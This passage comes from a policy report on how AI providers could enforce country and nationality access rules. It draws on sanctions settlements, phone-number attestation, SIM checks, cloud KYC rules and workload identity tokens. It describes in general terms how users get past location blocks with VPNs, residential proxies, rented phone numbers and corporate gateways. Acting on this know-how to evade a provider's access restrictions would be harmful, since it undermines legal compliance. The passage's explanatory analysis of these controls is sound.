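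When a request comes from a cloud server, the provider may apply its regional rule to the data centre's location instead of the user's. Google says that for Colab, its service for running code on Google's machines, the restriction depends on where the Colab machine is, whatever country the user is in. *Cannot access Google's Gemini API from a Cloudflare Worker* reports that a developer in Melbourne, where Google offers its Gemini models, got an unsupported-location error when the call went through Cloudflare, whose data centres run customers' code around the world. *Gemini API Access Issue* reports the same error from a server that several lookup tools placed in San Jose, California. These two complaints show that someone in a permitted country, or with a server in one, can fail the check, but not how often this happens.

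Company gateways can cause the opposite error. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* relays a report that the Chinese financial company Ant gave employees Claude accounts through its intranet, which was connected to its Singapore entity. Even with a perfect IP location database, Anthropic would have seen an address in Singapore, a supported location, wherever the employee was sitting.

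### Companies that had location data and ignored it

US sanctions, enforced by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), forbid most dealings with Iran, Cuba, North Korea and certain other places. OFAC can penalise a company that did not know where its customers were, though it usually reduces the penalty if the company took care. Most cases end in a settlement, in which OFAC describes the breaches as "apparent violations". Several settlements involve companies that had users' IP addresses but did not check whether they were from sanctioned places.

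BitPay, an Atlanta company, lets shops accept digital currency. It screened the shops, its direct customers, but not the people who bought from them. OFAC (2021) found that BitPay sometimes received a buyer's name, postal address, email address and phone number, and that from November 2017 it also had buyers' IP addresses. Between 2013 and 2018 it nevertheless processed 2,102 payments, worth about $129,000, from people who appeared to be in Iran, Cuba, North Korea and other sanctioned places. BitPay settled for $507,375.

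BitPay then blocked IP addresses that appeared to come from four sanctioned countries, and began checking buyers' postal addresses and the country endings of their email addresses. It also required photo ID and a selfie for payments of $3,000 or more. An AI provider has a similar relationship with the people who use its customers' applications, but it usually doesn't receive their IP addresses.

ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange run from Denver, knew much less about its users. It acknowledged to OFAC that IP addresses were the "only available indicator" of users' locations, but it had no sanctions programme and did not screen those addresses. According to OFAC (2025), it made 17,183 exchanges worth $12.57 million with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. ShapeShift settled for $750,000, about 6% of that value, partly because it had already closed and had little money. OFAC also advised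 other companies to collect location data as well as use it, so collecting none may not protect a company.

The virtual currency exchange Kraken checked its customers when they signed up and screened them daily afterwards. Orrick's *OFAC settles with virtual currency exchange to resolve IP address screening deficiencies* (2022) reports that Kraken still served users who appeared to be in Iran when they traded, and that it paid $362,158 to settle the case. In *Restraining the Kraken*, the law firm Holland & Knight concluded that a company's duties do not end with the first check. For an AI provider, this would mean checking a user's location when each request arrives, as well as at sign-up.

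A company can also check the wrong address. The brokerage TradeStation blocked users by location with a firewall and a check of the user's IP address at login. In 2018 it introduced new software for its mobile app that ran on its own server in the United States. From then on, the login check for mobile users read that server's address and placed them all in the United States. An AI provider can make the same mistake if it looks up the address of a customer's server instead of the user's.

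The firewall still protected the mobile app until June 2021, when an employee turned it off for an update and forgot to turn it back on. It stayed off for almost a year. TradeStation had a tool that simulated visits from sanctioned countries, but its internet and cloud suppliers blocked the test visits before they arrived. A daily email about blocked visits also stopped because nobody renewed the subscription, and the compliance staff did not act on its absence for more than eight months. TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from 481 trades by users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, and settled for $1,110,661. OFAC (2026) recommended regular independent testing and suggested that controls might include location blocking and VPN detection software.

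OFAC's demands were modest compared with those in the June 2026 order to Anthropic. OFAC wanted companies to use the evidence they had and make sure their blocks worked. It did not expect them to be able to determine every customer's location from an IP address.

### Disguised connections

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through the VPN company's server, so websites receive the server's address. A rented server can do the same for one customer. A residential proxy sends the traffic through a home internet connection, so the address looks like an ordinary household's. Some households agree to this for money, often by installing an app, and others have a device that criminals have infected.

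VPNs and rented servers are the easiest to recognise, because their addresses usually belong to hosting companies and detection services keep lists of them. But location databases often give the wrong country for a VPN server. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Weinberg, Cho and colleagues used delay measurements to locate 2,269 servers belonging to seven VPN and proxy services. At least a third were not in the country the service advertised, although the databases tended to match the advertised country. Many were in countries where hosting is cheap, such as Germany and the Netherlands.

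Residential proxies are much harder to detect, and blocking one may also block the family that lives at that address. They are also plentiful. Mi, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Resident Evil*, bought access to five residential proxy services and collected about six million addresses in more than 230 countries and territories. In 2024 the US Justice Department shut down 911 S5, a service that sold access to infected home computers and had used more than 19 million addresses. These figures overstate the number of households, because they count addresses over time and many home connections change address often.

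Independent figures are lacking on how many disguised users a provider catches. Companies that sell detection publish accuracy claims, but outsiders can rarely test them. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's safeguards had "often failed", although many users in China said they had been suspended despite taking precautions.

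OFAC treats helping users hide their location much more seriously than failing to detect users in sanctioned places. Exodus, which makes cryptocurrency wallet software, settled for $3,103,360 over 254 apparent violations. OFAC (2025) found that Exodus staff knew about the sanctions and in some cases advised users in Iran to hide their location with a VPN. Exodus paid about $12,200 per apparent violation, compared with about $44 for ShapeShift, though ShapeShift's closure explains part of the difference.

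Most reasons for using a VPN are unrelated to access rules. Employers require them for remote work, and travellers use them on hotel networks. Journalists use them to protect sources, and people who have left a violent partner may use one to hide where they now live. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) describes how people in China use VPNs to get past censorship, and how the government has made VPNs harder to obtain.

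A provider that refused every known VPN address would turn away all these people, while someone with a good residential proxy would still get in. It would do better to treat a VPN address as no evidence of location and look at other signals, such as the payment card. If the rule covers only one sensitive model, the provider could ask VPN users to disconnect before using that model. Some could not do so safely, but they would lose access only to that model.

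### Where someone is and where they live

Documents can prove that a person lives in a permitted country, but not that they are there today. Between 2016 and 2021, more than 200 customers of the brokerage Interactive Brokers made nearly 12,000 transactions from Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea. OFAC (2025) found that the vast majority had given the firm information showing that they ordinarily lived elsewhere, but IP data, sometimes with further research, placed them in sanctioned locations. Many of the documents may have been accurate. A Dubai resident who places a trade while visiting her parents in Tehran is trading from Iran, even if her residence permit is valid. The firm paid $11,832,136 in a settlement that also covered other breaches.

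OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules depend on where the user is at the time. OpenAI forbids access from unsupported countries, and Anthropic limits Claude to people "physically located" in a supported one (*I don't have a phone number from a supported location*). A London accountant would therefore lose access during a week in Shanghai.

Both companies also use signals more closely tied to residence. Anthropic requires a phone number from a supported location to log in, and OpenAI blocks payment methods from unsupported countries. A Russian who has moved to Tbilisi is in a supported country, but she could not use her Russian phone number to log in to Claude or her Russian bank card to pay OpenAI.

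OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that travellers who connected from an unsupported region may still see the error after they return home. It suggests clearing the browser's cookies or trying another browser, so the website may be storing the earlier result on the user's device. To cancel a subscription billed directly by OpenAI, a user who can't get back in has to contact the company's support staff.

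Unsupported countries vary by provider. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists 188 places for its API, and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* listed 176 in spring 2026. In June, Google listed 230 for the Gemini API, largely because it names small territories such as Greenland and Puerto Rico separately.

| Place | OpenAI API | Claude | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, Syria, North Korea | No | No | No |
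| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Ethiopia, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes, "with certain exceptions" | Yes | Yes |

All three companies are American and subject to the same sanctions, so the law alone can't explain the differences. Anthropic attributes its restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks", and companies can judge those risks differently. A developer in Addis Ababa can use OpenAI's and Google's APIs but not Claude, and the lists don't include a reason.

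OpenAI's page does not name the exceptions for Ukraine. They presumably include Crimea and the Russian-held parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, which US sanctions cover. To enforce them, a provider needs to locate users within Ukraine, and IP databases are much less reliable at that than at identifying the country. It also needs a complete list of the excluded places. Interactive Brokers did not block Crimea until May 2019, and then left out addresses in Sevastopol, one of Crimea's largest cities, for another two years. Conversely, if a database placed Kherson addresses in Crimea, whose edge is about 100 km away, the provider would wrongly block people in Kherson.

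## Phone networks and what a carrier can vouch for

Unlike an AI provider, a phone carrier knows which SIM card a number is assigned to, who pays the bill and roughly where the phone is, even when the phone's IP address points to another country. American carriers already share some of this information with each other in a signed statement sent with each call, and several years of use have shown how often these statements are wrong.

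### How American carriers sign calls

Caller ID used to be easy to fake because the caller's equipment supplied the number and the networks passed it on. In response, Congress passed a law in 2019 requiring carriers to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing caller ID, on their internet-based networks by June 2021. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the system and comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies. The carrier that puts a call onto the network writes a short token containing the calling number, the number called, the time, and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. It signs the token with a private key and adds a link to the certificate that holds the matching public key.

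To get a certificate, a carrier first needs a credential from iconectiv, the company that administers the system under rules set by an industry body, the STI Governance Authority. The carrier shows this credential to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so a carrier that loses its credential soon loses the ability to sign.

| Grade | What the signing carrier claims | Typical call |
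|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | A clinic calls from a number that its carrier assigned |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | The clinic displays a number from another carrier |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller | A call enters the country from abroad |

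Suppose a clinic in Denver calls a patient in Ohio.

1. The clinic's phone system asks its carrier to connect the call and supplies the clinic's main number as caller ID.
2. The carrier finds that it assigned this number to the clinic, and chooses grade A.
3. It signs the token and puts it in a header of the message that sets up the call.
4. A second carrier forwards the message across the country with the header unchanged.
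5. The patient's carrier fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and tests the signature. It also compares the token's numbers and time with those of the call, so that nobody can reuse an old token.
6. Software at the patient's carrier weighs the result with other evidence and connects the call, labels it as likely spam or blocks it.

If the second carrier used older equipment that does not run on internet protocols, the token would be lost at step 4. The patient's carrier would then receive an unsigned call from an honest clinic.

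### How often the grade is wrong

TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of carriers that use its products. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus has seen, up from 38.0% eleven months earlier (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025). Both figures cover only carriers that use TransNexus products and may not match the whole country. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, found that carriers signed 85% of the traffic between the largest US networks in 2025 but only 17.5% between smaller ones.

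| Grade, August 2026 | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The three grades add up to 47.5% of calls, and TransNexus does not explain the rest of the 54.8%. The grades are still somewhat informative, since a C call is almost five times as likely as an A call to be a robocall (an automated call, which may be legal). But A calls are so common that they include many robocalls. The table's figures work out to about 541 robocalls graded A, 217 graded B and 624 graded C per 100,000 calls, so about 39% of the graded robocalls had the best grade. The FCC quotes a higher figure for illegal calls, 48%, from Numeracle, a company that sells caller verification.

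Carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls give grade A about as often as other carriers. In August, the ten worst carriers in TransNexus's ranking by this measure gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, the same percentage as for graded calls overall.

Nobody has a right to use an invalid number, such as one that no carrier has assigned, so an A-level attestation on a call from one is always a mistake or a lie. The FCC cites TNS data from the first half of 2025 in which certain top-tier carriers gave an A to around 8% of their invalid-number calls, and other carriers to 57%. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls made using faked numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B.

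### What a valid signature proves

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The carrier Lingo Telecom had signed 3,978 of these calls with an A-level attestation, although the caller ID was fake. Lingo had relied on its customer's general promise to use only numbers it was entitled to. The signatures were valid, but they showed only that Lingo had vouched for the calls.

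A call can also correctly receive an A and still be fraudulent. A swindler who rents a number from a carrier under a real company's name has a verified link to that number. The grade covers only the right to use the number, not what the caller intends to say. TNS also blames SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards and make calls from elsewhere look like local mobile calls.

The signature is most useful after a call, because investigators can go straight to the carrier that vouched for it. Some carriers apparently try to prevent this. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some signers deliberately route calls over older links so that their signatures disappear on the way.

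### What happened to carriers that signed too freely

Lingo paid $1 million to settle its case. Most carriers, however, have faced little penalty for bad grading. The Governance Authority told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a carrier's credential on its own initiative, except for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It has revoked credentials after FCC enforcement actions. It also said it had taken up complaints about improper grades and that the carriers concerned had fixed the problem. The FCC knows of no certification authority that the Governance Authority has suspended or removed.

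Carriers have a reason to be lenient, since they earn money from the calls they are supposed to judge. The carriers responsible do not seem hard to identify. The conferencing company ZipDX analysed a set of calls and told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal ones.

The FCC's strongest sanction is exclusion from its Robocall Mitigation Database, because American carriers may accept calls only from companies listed there. The FCC removed more than 1,200 companies in August 2025. STI-GA (2026), the Governance Authority's report on that year, confirms that government orders led to the removal of many authorised carriers and the addition of many others. *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (Keith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC ordered carriers to block all traffic from Digital Solutions Inc., which had repeatedly broken the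 robocall rules.

The FCC has also made carriers more responsible for each signature. Under a rule that took effect in September 2025, a carrier may hire another company to sign its calls, but must choose the grade itself and use its own certificate. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to ban improper grades explicitly and to stop carriers from relying on a general promise like the one Lingo accepted. The proposal would also require carriers to collect details of everyone who owns 10% or more of any carrier that sends them traffic. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) suggests publishing ratings of retail carriers, which might reflect whether they sign calls and how they respond to investigators.

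In November the FCC voted to require internet-phone companies to have new national-security certifications before they get US phone numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, reported that the vote also barred several Chinese telecom firms from direct access.

### Checks that carriers sell to other businesses

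Carriers also offer checks to businesses outside the phone industry. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs a programme called Open Gateway to make these services consistent across carriers. The open-source project CAMARA (2026) writes the shared technical definitions, so a bank can request the same check from Vodafone and Orange. Three of the checks are relevant to access rules.

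The number check shows whether a phone number belongs to the SIM in the connected phone. In Vodafone's version, the phone proves to the carrier that it holds the SIM's secret key and gets a temporary token. The app sends the token to its own server, which exchanges it for permission to query the carrier. Vodafone then compares the claimed number with the one on its network. The user never sees a code, so a scammer can't trick them into reading one out. Orange's *Number Verification 0.4.0-wip* rules out texted codes and passwords as substitutes for authentication over the mobile network.

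The SIM-swap check shows whether a number has recently moved to a new SIM. Telefónica's *SIM Swap API* lists the Spanish bank BBVA as a user, and the GSMA says British operators also offer the check.

For the location check, the business supplies a point and a radius, and the carrier replies whether the phone is inside that circle. Orange's *Device Location Verification* can answer true, false, partial or unknown. A partial answer comes with a match rate, the percentage of the network's estimated area that lies inside the circle. If the network can place a phone only within an area of 40 square kilometres, and 30 of those are inside the circle, the rate is 75%. A circle is poorly suited to a rule about countries, but CAMARA also defines a roaming check that can return the country a phone is in. That check would correctly locate the American in Dubai whose phone shows an American address.

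Whether and how a user must consent depends on the check and on local law. Telefónica (2025) requires the user's consent for location, and Nokia's *Location verification*, a guide for developers, warns that location queries may have serious privacy implications. Telefónica's *Number Verification API* leaves consent to the phone's operating system in the newer version of the number check. Fraud checks such as SIM swap may have a legal basis other than consent in some countries.

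Commercial coverage is limited and uneven. GSMA's *Open Gateway* (2026) reports that operators with 80% of the world's mobile connections have signed up, but commercial services run on only 85 networks in 50 markets. It counts 75 launches of the SIM-swap check, 64 of the number check and 27 of the location check. North America has 10 launches in total, compared with 98 in Europe.

These checks suit phone apps because the carrier can authenticate the phone that makes the request. The number check originally needed a mobile data connection. The newer version also works over Wi-Fi and through a VPN, but Telefónica offered it only on Android, with iPhone support planned for 2026. Laptop apps can use these checks if the user scans a code with their phone.

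An API call from one server to another involves no phone. The forty-person engineering firm's server has no SIM, and the AI provider doesn't know the employees' phone numbers. An application's server can ask a carrier about a user's location, but Orange requires it to get a token for that user first. The firm could verify each employee's phone number at login and pass on the result, but the provider would then rely on the firm to match results to requests. Many work phones are also in the employer's name, so the carrier may not know who uses them.

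### Stolen and rented numbers

In SIM-swap fraud, a criminal gets a carrier to move a victim's number to the criminal's own SIM, and then receives the victim's calls and login codes. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton tested this in 2020 on 50 of their own prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US carriers. They succeeded with 39, including every account at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. The FBI received 982 complaints of SIM swapping in 2024, with losses of about $26 million, down from 2,026 complaints and $73 million in 2022. Better defences may explain part of the fall, but the figures include only crimes reported to the FBI.

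In January 2024, criminals used a SIM swap to take control of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account. A man with a forged ID had obtained a replacement SIM at a phone shop. A number check after the swap would have returned "true", because the number now belonged to the criminal's SIM. A SIM-swap check would have flagged the change, but it also flags everyone who has just replaced a lost phone. A service can ask these users for a second kind of evidence for a few days instead of refusing them.

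Rented phone numbers are a bigger threat to AI providers than stolen ones. Anthropic requires a phone number from a supported country, but websites rent out numbers for just long enough to receive one code. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 for a US number, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one, according to the University of Cambridge's Online Trust and Safety Index. At these prices, a texted code slows down mass sign-ups but provides almost no evidence of where someone lives. A network-based number check would be harder to pass with a rented number, because the seller would have to run the check on the phone that holds the SIM.

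### What mandatory registration achieved

Governments have tried to make phone numbers better evidence of identity by requiring people to show ID when they buy a SIM. By 2021 the GSMA had counted 157 countries with such a rule for prepaid SIMs. Governments usually justify the rule as a way to fight crime and terrorism.

There is little evidence that requiring phone users to register reduces crime. The GSMA's 2016 report on registration found no empirical evidence of a direct reduction. The GSMA's members pay for registration and would like less of it, but governments have had strong reasons to publish contrary evidence. Mexico began registering phone users in 2009 and repealed the law about three years later, after senators reported that extortion calls had risen by 40% and kidnappings by 8%. These figures show no visible benefit, but Mexico was in the middle of a drug war, so they don't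 show that registration made crime worse. Police may still have used the records to solve individual cases, which national crime figures would not reveal.

Registration fails in part because shops and carriers have little reason to check carefully. In 2023, investigators in the Philippines told senators that they had registered a SIM using a picture of a monkey. Registration alone doesn't make numbers expensive to rent either. Russia and Japan both require ID for a SIM, yet in the Cambridge index, a Russian number cost $0.08, about a sixtieth of the Japanese price.

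SIM registration also harms honest users. In April 2022, Nigeria barred outgoing calls from more than 70 million lines because their owners had not linked them to a national identity number. Some of those lines were surely spare or fraudulent, but people without identity papers also lost the ability to make calls. Registration also ends anonymous calling, which protects some of the same people as VPNs do, and it creates databases worth stealing. Later in 2022, a hacker offered to sell what appeared to be 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM-registration records, though the government denied being the source.

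### Grading the users behind a model request

An AI provider could borrow the idea of graded statements by having business customers attach a signed grade to each request, using tokens issued by their own systems. The top grade would mean that the customer had checked the user's nationality or profession against a document or personnel record. The middle grade would mean that the customer knew the user but had not checked the attribute. The lowest grade would mean that the customer was passing on a stranger's request.

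If only the top grade gave access to a restricted model, every customer would have a motive to use it, as carriers do with grade A, so the provider would need ways to catch false grades. It could look for impossible claims, the equivalent of an A on an invalid number. If the engineering firm has forty staff and sends top grades for 300 supposed employees, most of those grades must be wrong. The provider could also ask for the records behind a random sample of users. If a tenth of a customer's top grades were false, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one, though the reviewer would still have to recognise the false record.

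Finding errors achieves little unless the customer is then penalised for them. A provider can do this more easily than the Governance Authority, because it has a contract with each direct customer, sees all of that customer's traffic, and can switch off a key within seconds. But it also earns money from the traffic, as carriers do, so an outside auditor might have to check whether it ever penalises a large customer. A sensible penalty for a first offence would be to ignore the customer's top grades for some months while leaving ordinary access alone, since penalties that end a business give its staff a strong reason to hide mistakes.

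Users who are honestly given low grades need protection too. Convo, which connects Deaf callers through sign-language interpreters, told the FCC that its users' calls might get a C and that carriers might then block them or mark them as spam. A small firm without a personnel department could face the same problem with a model provider. If the middle grade still gave the firm access to the ordinary models, it would lose little by being honest about what it can't verify.

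Resellers would need a separate rule. When a phone company resells service, the carrier that signs the call often knows only the reseller, and the FCC has proposed that the company serving the caller directly should choose the grade. Similarly, an AI model router would have to forward its customer's signed statement unchanged. If it substituted its own, the provider could hold only the router to account, even though another business had checked the user.

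## Cloud providers, US-person regions and machine identity

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies that rent out computing power that they did not have to determine their customers' nationality. In January 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required them to identify their foreign customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) already reserves some data centres for export-controlled work and lets only US persons own accounts there. Cloud systems can also issue signed statements about the programs that run on them, and AI providers have begun to accept these in place of API keys.

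### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

AI policy researchers argued in 2023 that the US government should require compute providers, which rent out the chips that train AI models, to run know-your-customer checks. Government and industry would agree on a threshold of computing power and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The researchers considered this more precise than controls on chip sales alone, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer rents and cut the customer off at any time.

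The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) also describes an older problem, in which foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not keep track of who their customers are. A 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for this reason, and a 2023 order on AI added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large models.

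The proposed rule covered US companies that offer "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It placed the same duties on US resellers but not on foreign subsidiaries. A US provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't resell cloud services.

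A company that only answers prompts probably fell outside the definition, because its customers send text to software that the company chose. But BIS had to work out how to separate foreign customers from American ones, as Anthropic would in June 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the draft's procedure in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

1. The provider collects the applicant's name, address, payment source, email address and phone number, the places where they will use the service, and the IP addresses that they connect from. A company also names its beneficial owners, which here means anyone who owns at least 25% of it or exercises substantial control.
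2. The provider decides whether the applicant and all the beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account.
3. If any of them is foreign, the provider uses documents, other records or both to form a "reasonable belief" about who they are.
4. If it can't, it follows its own written policy on when to refuse the account, restrict it or close it, and on how to help honest customers who fail.
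5. The provider keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or someone last uses it.

BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought they were unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models, and to tell BIS each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. Identity checkers rarely publish how often verification fails, so the annual reports might have been useful even to the rule's opponents.

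The draft counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, along with citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law. All four users from the June 2026 example would therefore have passed at step 2, the tourist in Berlin because she is a citizen and the other three because they are in the country. The June order excluded two of the four, the German engineer and the Brazilian student. A provider has to find out which definition of "US person" a rule uses before it can check whether a user qualifies.

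### Objections and later rules

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosts and cloud companies, objected most strongly to step 2. Anyone on the internet might be foreign, so a provider must check every customer to be confident which ones are American. BIS partly conceded this. It proposed that providers collect the basic data from every applicant but verify only the foreign ones, and it asked the public whether those data would be enough to tell the two groups apart. They probably wouldn't be, since people abroad can also have American cards and phone numbers.

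The coalition also thought the definition of infrastructure was so vague that it might cover blog hosts and cloud storage. It disputed BIS's estimate that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39, citing a survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each review. The bank figures are a poor guide to checking an ordinary cloud customer, because banks also investigate where a customer's money comes from, and automated checks now cost a few dollars. The bank figures are more plausible for a business like Tallow, which has owners in three countries.

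Critics also doubted that the checks would work. The coalition quotes a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which found the checks "unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure and likely to annoy allies. The committee's members come from the industry that would have paid for the checks, but some commenters on an earlier version of the plan also told BIS that skilled attackers would evade them. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little about the threat in the nine years since it declared a national emergency over it. BIS could answer that it wanted records for tracing attackers as well as a way to stop them, but an attacker who had hired someone to open the account would leave a record of the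 wrong person.

Much of the trouble came from using one rule to address both frontier model training and hacking. Training a frontier model takes so much rented computing power that a threshold can exempt nearly every customer from checks. A hacker may need only one cheap server, which a threshold would miss, so the provider has to check small accounts as well.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the provisions on foreign resellers and AI training. AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025.

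The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since added customer checks to its controls on chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of licence applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. To qualify, the seller must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The seller must also list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one.

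A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It applies to exporters of advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 570 chips at the January rule's performance limit. The rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting the chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

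This rule is closer to the 2023 proposal than the 2024 draft was. It has a threshold and depends on where a company and its parent are headquartered, so a data centre does not have to ask individuals about their citizenship. Tallow could rent a few chips without reaching the threshold alone, but an operator with many such customers may have to add their rentals together, which would mean investigating small customers too.

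### A cloud region for US persons

Some AWS customers store designs for weapons and military aircraft. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict the release of such data to foreign persons, even inside the United States, much as the deemed-export rule does for other technology. AWS runs two isolated groups of US data centres, called GovCloud, for such data and other sensitive government work. GovCloud's requirements depend on a person's role.

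| Role | What AWS requires | Who is responsible for checking |
|---|---|---|
| AWS staff who run the region | US citizenship | AWS, as their employer |
| Account owner | US-person status | AWS, which can ask for documents to support the owner's statements |
| Customer's employee with a login | Nothing about nationality | The customer |
| User of the customer's application | Nothing about nationality | The customer |

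AWS's pages are slightly inconsistent about the third row. AWS tells new customers that only US persons may hold "account credentials", which could mean every login. AWS's *Maintaining U.S. International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) Compliance* requires the account owner to be a US person, even if the account holds no arms data, but not the customer's individual users or the people who use its applications. AWS's sign-up instructions describe a US person as a citizen or green card holder. Like many summaries of the June order, they leave out refugees and people with asylum, whom ITAR also counts as US persons.

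The staff rule is stricter than ITAR in another way, because it excludes permanent residents. AWS employs the staff, so it can easily check that they meet the rule. According to AWS, an independent assessor has audited the GovCloud environment and its controls. That audit is evidence about how AWS runs the region, but a customer could still give a login to the wrong person.

Contracts and the law make the customer responsible for its own users. AWS maintains that a cloud company is not an exporter of the data its customers store. A customer that keeps arms data in GovCloud must be registered with the State Department, run an effective compliance programme, and restrict its users as the regulations require. Resellers pass the same duties on to their customers. Mission Cloud's *AWS GovCloud Terms and Conditions* requires the customer to verify that every end user who opens its content is eligible,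 and to give AWS supporting documents on request.

Suppose the forty-person engineering firm wins a contract to design parts for a military drone. Its finance director, an American, opens a GovCloud account. The firm then uses its personnel records to identify the six foreign nationals and gives them no access to the drone files. AWS never learns who the six are. If the firm gives one of them a login anyway, AWS will see an ordinary authorised user opening a file, and the firm will be responsible for the unlicensed export.

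This nationality rule works at the level of an organisation. AWS needs to establish the status of one owner, and the employer, which has the records, does the same for the other thirty-nine people. The arrangement also suits the employer, because its business depends on the designs and it could lose the contract and face penalties if they leak.

An AI provider could offer a restricted model on similar terms, with two differences. The firm has much less reason to keep a foreign colleague away from someone else's model than from its own drone designs, so the provider would need audits and penalties to make it comply. Legal responsibility would also have to shift away from the provider. Lutnick's order made Anthropic responsible for every foreign person who used its models, whatever a customer had promised, so a provider could rely on a customer's word only if the government accepted it too.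 In 2024, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition similarly proposed letting cloud companies rely on customers' certifications about the AI models those customers train.

### One token, field by field

Even with a good contract, a provider has to decide what to do with each request, and workload identity federation gives it better evidence for that decision than an API key does. A workload is a running program, such as the engineering firm's internal assistant. The program gets a short-lived signed token from an identity system the customer already uses and exchanges it for temporary access to the model, so it doesn't have to store a fixed key.

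Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the setup. The firm's administrator registers the identity system as an issuer, so Anthropic knows which public keys to use to check signatures. The administrator also creates a service account, a "non-human identity" with no email address or password, and writes a rule stating which tokens may act as that account. Suppose the assistant's server presents this token at 10:05.

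| Field | Content | What Anthropic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The firm's identity system | The firm has registered this issuer, and the signature matches one of its public keys |
| Subject | The staff assistant | The firm's rule admits this program |
| Audience | Anthropic's API | The firm's system made the token for Anthropic and not for some other service |
| Expiry | 10:15 | The time has not passed |

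If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token, which the server attaches to its requests. The access token lasts as long as the firm's rule allows (an hour by default) or twice the time left on the first token, whichever is shorter. The first token has ten minutes left, so the access token will work for twenty, until 10:25. A thief who copies it at 10:20 can use it for five minutes. To continue after 10:25, the server must get a new token from the firm's identity system, so the firm can cut off a compromised program by refusing to issue one.

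OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes nearly the same exchange and gives an example in which the subject is one branch of a code repository. OpenAI also accepts certificates, which providers don't usually get from customers. A server that uses a certificate must present it when exchanging its identity for an access token and again with each request, so a thief who has only the access token can't use it.

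Old keys can undo some of these benefits. If a firm leaves a fixed Anthropic key in the program's settings, Anthropic's software uses that key instead of the tokens and gives no warning, so the firm may wrongly believe it has stopped using fixed keys.

None of the four fields names an employee, so Anthropic still can't tell the forty users apart.

### Adding "this user is a US person"

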